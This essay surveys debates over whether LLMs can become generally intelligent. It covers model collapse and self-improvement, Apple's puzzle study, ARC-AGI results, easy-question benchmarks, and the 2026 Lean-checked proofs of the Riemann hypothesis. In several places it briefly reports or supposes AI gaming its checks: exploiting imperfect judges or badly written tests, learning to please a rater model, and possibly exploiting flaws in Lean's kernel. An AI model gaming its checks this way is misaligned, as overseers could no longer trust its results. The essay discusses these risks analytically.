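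A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can handle an unlimited range of situations and follow instructions for any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so some human behaviour must be as hard to predict as a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and usually do such calculations on paper, and that learning becomes much easier if the data include the written steps. Guerzhoy also argues that one can always pick out behaviour nobody could learn, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that failing to predict those messages has no bearing on whether a machine is intelligent, because other people can't predict them either.

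To repair the theorem, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains enough hard patterns that no learning method could learn it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that this is impossible, and he hasn't proved that human behaviour is easy to learn. Even a repaired theorem would describe how the work grows as situations get larger, which would not by itself establish how much work is needed for situations of the size people deal with.

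In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong or something almost infinitely unlikely happened. This counts against the idea that no process could produce them. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples and took billions of years. But because the theorem is about learning from examples, it would not apply to a system that became generally intelligent in some other way, such as by practising on problems that a computer can mark.

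### Prediction, compression and programs

A third argument starts from information theory, the mathematical study of communication founded by Claude Shannon. Zenil argued in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (January 2026) that LLMs cannot improve themselves into AGI without an additional ability he calls symbolic model synthesis. A later version of the paper describes LLMs as Shannon compressors.

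Prediction and compression are closely related. A good compression program gives short codes to likely text, and each token takes about as many bits as its loss measured in base 2. A token with a probability of one in eight, for example, takes three bits. An LLM's training loss therefore also measures how much the model could compress its training text.

Zenil contrasts this with a search for the process that produced the data. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, one can record how often each appears or guess the program "list the even numbers". Only the program implies that 10 comes next. The guess may be wrong, since endless other programs produce the same first four numbers, but one can test it. An ideal predictor would consider every program that could have produced the data and give more weight to shorter ones. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out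 exactly.

Zenil's argument has three premises:

1. Training on text rewards an LLM for matching the statistics of the text, not for finding what produced them.
2. A model that trains on its own output gains no information about the world and gradually loses some.
3. An AI that improved itself into an AGI would have to rely more and more on its own output.

The first premise is true of the training objective but proves little about the trained network. The Othello network's objective rewarded only good predictions, yet the network formed an internal representation of the board. The later version of Zenil's paper concedes that a neural network could learn to carry out something like a search for programs, and claims only that the objective doesn't guarantee it.

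That version also reports a test of 26 downloadable LLMs on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. An ideal mixture of programs never falls far behind any method it includes. On any sequence, the reference mixture in the test would trail a simple digit-counting method by at most 3.32 bits. Every LLM trailed by more than that on its worst sequence, and the median gap was 36.5 bits. In longer tests of six models, the gap levelled off for three and kept growing for the other three. This is decent evidence that LLMs are not close approximations of Solomonoff induction, at least when they read bare digits. It is not much of an obstacle to AGI, because there is no reason to think people would pass the test.

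### Training on a model's own output

The second premise is better supported. Researchers call the loss of quality "model collapse". In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model repeatedly, each time on text generated by the previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare things disappear first. Suppose a model uses a certain expression once in every 100 samples, and its successor trains on 100 samples. There is a 37% chance that the expression appears in none of them. A successor that matches its training data exactly will then never use it, and neither will any later model. Zenil analyses a simple case of this, in which every round draws N samples from a finite list of items. If diversity is the chance that two random draws differ, then

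expected diversity after t rounds = starting diversity × (1 − 1/N)ᵗ

With 1,000 samples per round, half the diversity is gone after about 693 rounds, compared with about 693,000 rounds for a million samples. Sampling therefore makes the loss inevitable in a closed loop, but it can be extremely slow. When real models collapse within a few generations, other errors, such as imperfect training, must cause much of the loss.

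Errors also accumulate. If each new model adds a small random error, nothing corrects it in the next one, and the models drift away from the truth. Zenil supports this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information about its source. Training a model on its own output therefore can't restore a fact it has lost.

A regular supply of real data changes the result. Zenil considers training data in which a fixed share α is fresh and the rest comes from the current model. If the learner fits that mixture perfectly,

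gap after t rounds = (1 − α)ᵗ × starting gap

where the gap is the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. With 10% fresh data, the gap shrinks to about 12% of its original size after 20 rounds. Real learners are not perfect, and the picture for them is less rosy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic text can stop additional data from helping. A developer who keeps the original human text is still in a much better position than one who throws it away after each round.

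The data-processing inequality also does not rule out improvement through computation alone. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules. A program that plays itself for a week becomes a much better player, even though it has gained no information about chess in Shannon's sense. In the later version, Zenil makes a similar point, that extra computation can make it possible to find an explanation the data already supported.

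### The exception for outside tests

The third premise is the weakest, and Zenil's own paper contains the objection to it. A self-improving system can test its output instead of assuming it is true. It can write a program and time it, submit a proof to a checker, run an experiment, or play a game whose rules it can't change. The later version of the paper lists these four cases and concludes, "None of these systems is closed in the relevant sense." It also points out that a system could become more independent of people while collecting more evidence, because a more capable system can design better experiments.

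The stricter January text accepted that game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero improve without human data, but attributed this to a perfect judge, the rules of the game. It argued that no perfect judge exists for language or the physical world, and that a model will learn to exploit an imperfect one. That danger is real, but an imperfect test can still be useful. Scientists make progress despite faulty instruments and journals that publish mistakes, because later tests catch some of the errors.

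An experiment in the later version shows how much outside evidence matters. A program started with the first eight bits of a binary sequence and had to identify the rule behind it. The experiment used 48 target rules from a list of 11,250. Over 14 rounds, the program added more bits to its evidence, and then had to predict how the sequence continued.

| Source of the new bits | Accuracy on the continuation | Rule identified |
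|---|---|---|
| The program's own current guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, at positions the program chose | 100% | 100% |

In all three conditions, the program chose a rule that fitted all the evidence it had accepted. Consistency with that evidence therefore didn't reveal that the rule was wrong in the first condition, where it did little better than a coin toss.

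Zenil takes the experiment as support both for searching among explicit rules and for using outside evidence, but it supports the second much more strongly. The program searched among explicit rules in every condition, including the one where it learned almost nothing, so access to the true sequence made the difference. The experiment also never gave an ordinary neural network the true bits, so it can't show that such a network would have needed symbolic help.

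Zenil also defines "symbolic model synthesis" broadly, by what a system does rather than how it is built. A transformer LLM would qualify if it built models that a computer can run, used tools to test them, revised them after failures and kept the improvements. That leaves only the claim that a model can't improve itself indefinitely with nothing to check its ideas against, which few people at the big labs would dispute.

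### How much of current practice the exception covers

Zhang and colleagues' survey of self-improving systems supports that narrower claim. In one method, Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Another study in the survey found that LLMs without outside feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. The more ambitious systems depend on tests that people wrote. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that score well on external benchmarks.

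The main sources of training signal for LLMs fall under the exception to different degrees:

| Source of the signal | From outside the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Yes | New web text includes more and more AI output. |
| Software tests and proof checkers | Yes | A model may exploit a badly written test, or prove the wrong statement. |
| People's ratings | Yes, at first | Developers often train a second model to imitate the raters, and the first learns to please it. |
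| Another LLM's ratings | Partly | The two models may make the same mistakes. |
| The model's own criticism | No | Gains level off quickly. |

Model collapse requires that nobody use an outside standard to select which synthetic text to train on, so it clearly doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. When a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and trains on the three that an external checker accepts, nearly all the text is synthetic, but the model doesn't choose what to keep. Pretraining also depends mostly on text that people wrote, though it becomes more exposed to collapse as developers add synthetic text.

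The cases where one LLM marks another's work are uncertain. In Zenil's tests on digit sequences, when models departed from any mixture of the simple programs, those from the same family tended to depart in similar directions (a correlation of 0.47, against 0.29 for models from different families). Zenil calls the finding exploratory, and digit sequences differ greatly from essays or business plans. But if the pattern holds more widely, a judge from the same family as the writer will miss some of the writer's typical errors.

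LLM judges are most tempting for work that no program can grade. Such work can still be tested against outside evidence, such as whether a business plan makes money or a medical theory helps patients. But that evidence may take years to arrive and cost far more than running a software test. Self-improvement in those fields could therefore be much slower than in mathematics, for practical reasons that no theorem about text prediction settles.

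## Whether models can solve problems unlike their training data

A model's training distribution is the range of problems it trained on and how often each kind appeared. Suppose a network learns addition from random pairs of three-digit numbers. The sum 417 + 286 is in distribution even if it wasn't in the training data, because the same random process could have produced it. A sum of two ten-digit numbers is out of distribution. A network that gets many of these longer sums right has probably learned a method of adding that works on longer numbers than those it trained on.

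It is hard to tell whether a problem is unlike an LLM's training data. Companies rarely publish that data, and the public web contains something similar to almost any question a tester can write. Whether a problem counts as new also depends on how one describes it. A puzzle about actors and agents crossing a river may have new wording but the same structure as the old missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Developers also generate practice problems, so a model may have trained on a type of question that no website contains. Testers therefore look for indirect evidence by making a familiar problem longer, inventing puzzles and keeping them secret, or changing one detail of a well-known question.

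### Marcus's argument about extrapolation

Since the late 1990s, Marcus has argued that neural networks can handle new cases that lie between their training examples (interpolation) but not cases beyond them (extrapolation). General intelligence requires extrapolation, so in his view these networks fall short of it.

Marcus's best-known example is a network trained to copy binary numbers. It is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, such as 0110 and 1010. When given 1111, it outputs 1110, while people who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111. Training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal coming through it. The signal from the last digit was always 0, so that connection never changed, and the network learned only to end its answers in 0. Marcus concluded that people learn a rule containing a variable, "for any x, answer x", and that networks of this kind do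 not.

The example shows that a network can fit every training case and still miss the obvious rule, but not that every network must. How far a network extrapolates depends on its inductive bias. This one fails because each digit has its own separate connections. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying one digit can carry over to another.

"Between the examples" is also hard to define. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and LeCun used a common geometric definition, under which a new case counts as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of training cases. They found that this almost never happens with data of more than about 100 dimensions, such as photographs, so successful image classifiers extrapolate by that definition.

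Critics soon applied the argument to LLMs. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) wrote that LLMs' output is "confined within the training data". Part of their evidence was that GPT-4 scored about 94% on English questions from China's university entrance exam, but 11% on its fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions, or 16% when it wrote out its steps. They suggested that GPT-4 had crammed rather than learned to reason. Mathematics has since become one of LLMs' strongest subjects, but this improvement doesn't show whether later models learned to reason or just trained on more mathematics.

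### Apple's four puzzles

At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate the two by using puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
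- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model made 25 attempts at each level of difficulty, and a simulator checked every move. The main comparison was between reasoning models and ordinary versions of the same models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Past a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, even though they had most of their 64,000-token allowance left.

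Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of discs as before. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, where a model is less likely to have memorised the method. This is the study's best evidence for Marcus's argument, since a system with a general rule should be able to apply it to a larger case.

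The length of the solution also did not predict where the models failed. Claude solved almost every five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer examples of larger river crossings, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training data. If they are right, that would fit the view that familiarity matters more than difficulty. Another possible explanation is that every step in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a river crossing requires some search for a move that leaves nobody with the wrong agent.

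### How long the answers had to be

In the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment, including the length of the answers it required. To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens.

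| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of the 64,000-token allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

At 15 discs, the list of moves alone is five times longer than the model could write, so failing to produce it isn't evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this objection and dropped towers of more than 12 discs from a revised version of their paper. But most models had already collapsed before nine discs, where the list would have used only a small part of the output limit.

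Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models were cutting their answers short. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument, because with eight discs the first illegal or mistaken move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

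Random slips don't fully explain the collapse either. A model that solved 95% of five-disc towers would have an error rate of about 0.17% per move, and at that rate it would solve about 66% of eight-disc towers. Claude solved almost none of the eight-disc towers, so its errors must have become more frequent as the tower grew.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and nearly all their programs were correct. He ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but the result shows that the models could express the method as code. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the program is a textbook exercise that was almost certainly in their training data.

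Lawsen was right about the river crossings. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original study marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs. Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, later said he had intended the piece as satire (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), but his intent doesn't affect whether the objections were correct.

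The remaining finding is narrower than the title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they had to write out every step of a long procedure. Researchers got around this with better software within months. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had copies of a small OpenAI model solve a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each copy chose a single move using a strategy in its prompt, and the software took a vote among several copies before making the move. This shows that such models could apply the strategy reliably one step at a time, though people had supplied it and divided up the work.

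Newer models also make fewer slips without that help. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on easy questions and found 132 cases in which a model slipped while following a simple procedure on text. Five small, cheap models accounted for 111 of those cases, and the other 13 models for 21. These tasks are much shorter than a ten-disc tower, so they can't show whether the collapse has disappeared or now happens only on larger puzzles.

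### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of tests, uses new puzzles instead of longer ones. In the first two versions, each task has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule from a few pairs of grids. For example, the inputs might contain grey shapes with holes in them, and the outputs might show the shapes with one hole in blue and those with two in red. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the whole output grid correctly.

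After OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version, ARC Prize released a second version in 2025 with tasks that often combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major format change since 2019.

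| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best entry in the public contest | 24% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | under 1% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
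| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports the o3 score, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the launch scores for the games, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the two latest ARC-AGI-3 scores.

A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions they take to finish each level, compared with the median person who finished it. ARC Prize set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games, because many people took more actions than the median or didn't finish. Models scored under 1% in March, so the gap was still large. But many reports overstated it by comparing the models' scores with a human figure of 100%, which means only that people can solve every game.

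By September the comparison had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. However, the comparison counts only actions within a game. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the enormous amount of training that came before would also count against the model.

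### What the adapted setup changes

The gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises older parts of a long game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount it wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed the same pattern.

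The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws too strong a conclusion in its title. The adapted setup gives the model no rules, hints or extra tools for the games. It also can't explain the whole score, because Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features, while Astra reached 99.9%. The two figures come from different sets of games, but Sol had done better on the public set than on the hidden one, so a comparison on the same games would probably show a larger difference. Higher spending doesn't explain the score either, since Astra's best adapted run cost about $19,000 and its best standard run about $26,000.

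The adapted score is better for judging whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. It also shows how well a model performs when it must decide what is worth writing down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. Astra's standard scores were also erratic. It scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% on "low", while its adapted scores were all above 96%.

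### What the games say about extrapolation

ARC Prize keeps its test games hidden, so a model can't have memorised them. Astra's results therefore refute the claim that an LLM's output is confined to its training data, if that means it can only repeat or lightly rearrange what it has read. They also count against Marcus's view that networks need a separate symbolic part. While playing, Astra wrote itself a compact notation for the state of the game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a series of planned changes. In both setups it had to keep track of these symbols without running any code.

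Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the notation "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point, since Astra succeeded by building the kind of symbolic model he had long recommended. But a trained network built that model, which suggests that networks can learn to use variables without engineers adding a separate system for them. Marcus said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

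The games can't test that, because they are deterministic and have fixed goals. Developers also knew the format from March onwards and could have trained their models on similar games, so a high score on a new game may partly reflect practice with games of this type. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* suggest that skill at one format does not guarantee skill at another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Memory settings may explain part of this gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

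Specialised training can also earn a small model a middling score on ARC-AGI-2, so such a score need not indicate broad ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, although the two models faced different sets of tasks.

The 2026 contest entries also provide evidence on how much results depend on the software around the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available LLM and run without internet access. For the grid puzzles, separate agents write small programs and test them on the examples. For the games, an agent tries a few actions, then saves the rules it has confirmed or ruled out to files it can consult later. Frieder reports public leaderboard scores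 of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

No part of the system was trained on the test games, so it learned each one only by keeping notes, whereas Cole's leading 2024 entry depended on retraining. The evidence better supports Chollet's preferred method, a search through short programs, because Frieder's agents solve the grids in roughly that way.

### Easy questions that models still miss

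*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether a model can be trusted with easy problems, rather than whether it can solve new ones as ARC-AGI does. One of its questions is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 such questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

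The best five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the strict measure, which requires all 16 answers in a family to be right, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, so it would have completed only about 70% of the families if its errors had fallen at random. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. It answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four attempts and about 2% incorrectly on all four.

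Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability and mainly fail to use it consistently. Their evidence is that the best models solved every family of questions at least once. But a model got credit for a family if it answered any of the four questions correctly once, so it could fail the same variant every time and still pass. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. A missing ability explains those failures at least as well as inconsistency does.

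Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores also aren't error rates for everyday use. For people, they kept a family only if at least three of four had solved its original question. Despite this selection, individual people working without calculators or other aids answered only 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly. The leading models are therefore more accurate than a typical person on a single try at these questions. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row.

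Some of the errors are what we would expect if Marcus is right. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a detail the testers had changed, and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers in the study, though the rate must be higher on questions that contain such a trap. People make these mistakes too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

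A much larger share of the errors, 73%, came from misreading images, mostly by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Many answers were off by only one. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When the testers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. A model that has misread a picture can reason at length without correcting the mistake. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 does not expose this problem, because models receive each frame of a game as text.

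People and models also do badly at different tasks. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among people's best tasks and among the models' worst. Researchers call this uneven profile the "jagged frontier". It makes everyday judgements about machines unreliable, because a colleague who solves a hard logic problem can safely be assumed to be able to count the mugs on a table, but a model that solves the same problem may miscount them.

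## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about generality

LLMs proved two of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and computer science in the same week that Kelly and colleagues published findings about miscounted coffee mugs. Many people took the proofs as a sign that general intelligence had arrived or was close. Marcus and others replied that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check every step of a proof, and companies can train models on as many checked answers as they can afford.

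### Training on answers that a program can check

A reward is verifiable if a program can work it out without asking for anyone's opinion. Training on such rewards goes roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution, a piece of software with tests, or a theorem to prove.
2. The model makes several attempts, which differ because software picks the tokens partly at random.
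3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
5. The software moves on to another problem and repeats the process.

In the version that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on a number called the advantage:

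advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight more than 99% of the time, so developers need problems that are hard for the model but that it sometimes solves.

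The model can learn without example solutions, so it can find methods that no person has written down. But the reward depends only on what the program checks, so a proof that no one can follow gets the same reward as one that explains why the theorem is true.

### What Lean does

Lean is a language for writing mathematics as code, together with a program that checks the code. For example, an author might want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. The author has to name a whole number whose double is their sum, so they name m + n and cite the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, confirms that the rule gives exactly this equation. If the author had named m + n + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof, even if a persuasive explanation came with it.

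Longer proofs build on earlier theorems in the same way, down to a few axioms. Many of those theorems are in Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that a large community has written over several years. Labs can train a model by rewarding it when the kernel accepts its proof, and mathematicians can use the kernel to check finished proofs.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. If someone accidentally defined "even" as "divisible by three", Lean would accept correct proofs about the wrong numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls Lean a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing, but adds that experts still have to examine what the code has proved.

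### The Riemann hypothesis, from August to November

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the prime numbers stray from a simple pattern. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives an easy version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which treats each whole number x above 1 as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Up to one million, these chances add up to about 78,627 primes, while the true number is 78,498. According to the hypothesis, this gap never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which for one million is 1,000.

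In August 2026, Anthropic asked an internal research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude did not find a proof, but it improved a bound in a closely related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. By October, AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the gap can grow roughly as fast as n to the power 7/8 instead of 1/2.

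On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. He released a short announcement and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

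The next day, Lean's community certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four things that could have gone wrong:

| Possible problem | How the community ruled it out |
|---|---|
| Lean's version of the hypothesis does not match the real one. | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib. |
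| The code has errors and does not compile. | Dozens of people compiled all of it successfully. |
| The code proves some other theorem. | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match. |
| Lean has accepted an invalid step. | Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof. |

Aaronson had worried about the last of these. Bugs in Lean's kernel had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws. He bet on the proof anyway, because nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. The certification deals with most of his worry, because two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory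 is sound.

Checking the proof was also quick compared with finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same five theorems and passed every check.

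The second conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns how many steps a calculation needs, and had been open since the late 1970s. For a two-by-two grid of numbers, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that, as grids get larger, there is no such shortcut for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Both companies included Lean versions, as Aaronson describes in a later post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

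### How much the expert contributed

Marcus's first reason for denying that the proof amounts to AGI is that Alpöge had to guide the work. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI mathematics, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports this. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he "guided us to the right situation" for using them on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

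Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. The proof uses long chains of operations called theta lifts. Each lift stands in for a small part of something that an older proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis could use directly. Claude proposed that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should be √X links long, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also admits that he has little mastery of the area of mathematics used in this part of the proof, so he can't simply have told Claude what to do there.

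Alpöge works for Anthropic and has a reason to praise its product, though he would also gain from claiming more of the credit for himself. Marcus says the collaboration lasted months, but the timeline Mowshowitz summarises runs only from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result among its hundreds of manuscripts, to 16 November. However, Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, which presumably helped him recognise which ideas were promising.

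Marcus also wrote, two days after the announcement, that he had not heard of any new techniques in the proof. His caution was reasonable at the time, but the √X chain looks like a new technique. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, describes these chains as central to the proof's one hard estimate.

Needing a guide is weak evidence against general intelligence. Doctoral students in mathematics have supervisors who suggest problems and methods, and nobody concludes from this that the students lack general intelligence. Claude's failure in August is not decisive either, because the model Alpöge used in the autumn may have been stronger.

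A better argument for Marcus is that Alpöge supplied much of the judgement that is hardest to check, while Claude did more of the work that a computer could check. Lean can reject a bad step within seconds, but no program can check the decision to spend the next month on one approach instead of another. A mathematician may need weeks to find out that the choice was wrong.

### Lean and Deep Blue

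Marcus also argues that the proof relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in a field like medicine. He says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other subjects, and so far they have. Software comes closest to mathematics because programs have tests, but these usually cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

It is harder to say how much these tools contributed to the discovery itself. Alpöge describes using Claude to search for ideas as well as to formalise the argument, and a kernel can only check ideas that come from elsewhere. The original proof contains about eight times as much code as Mathlib, so Claude wrote a great deal that the library did not supply. But the short version is less than 4% of Mathlib's length, which suggests that much of the original code was unnecessary and that the library supplied much of what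 the proof needed.

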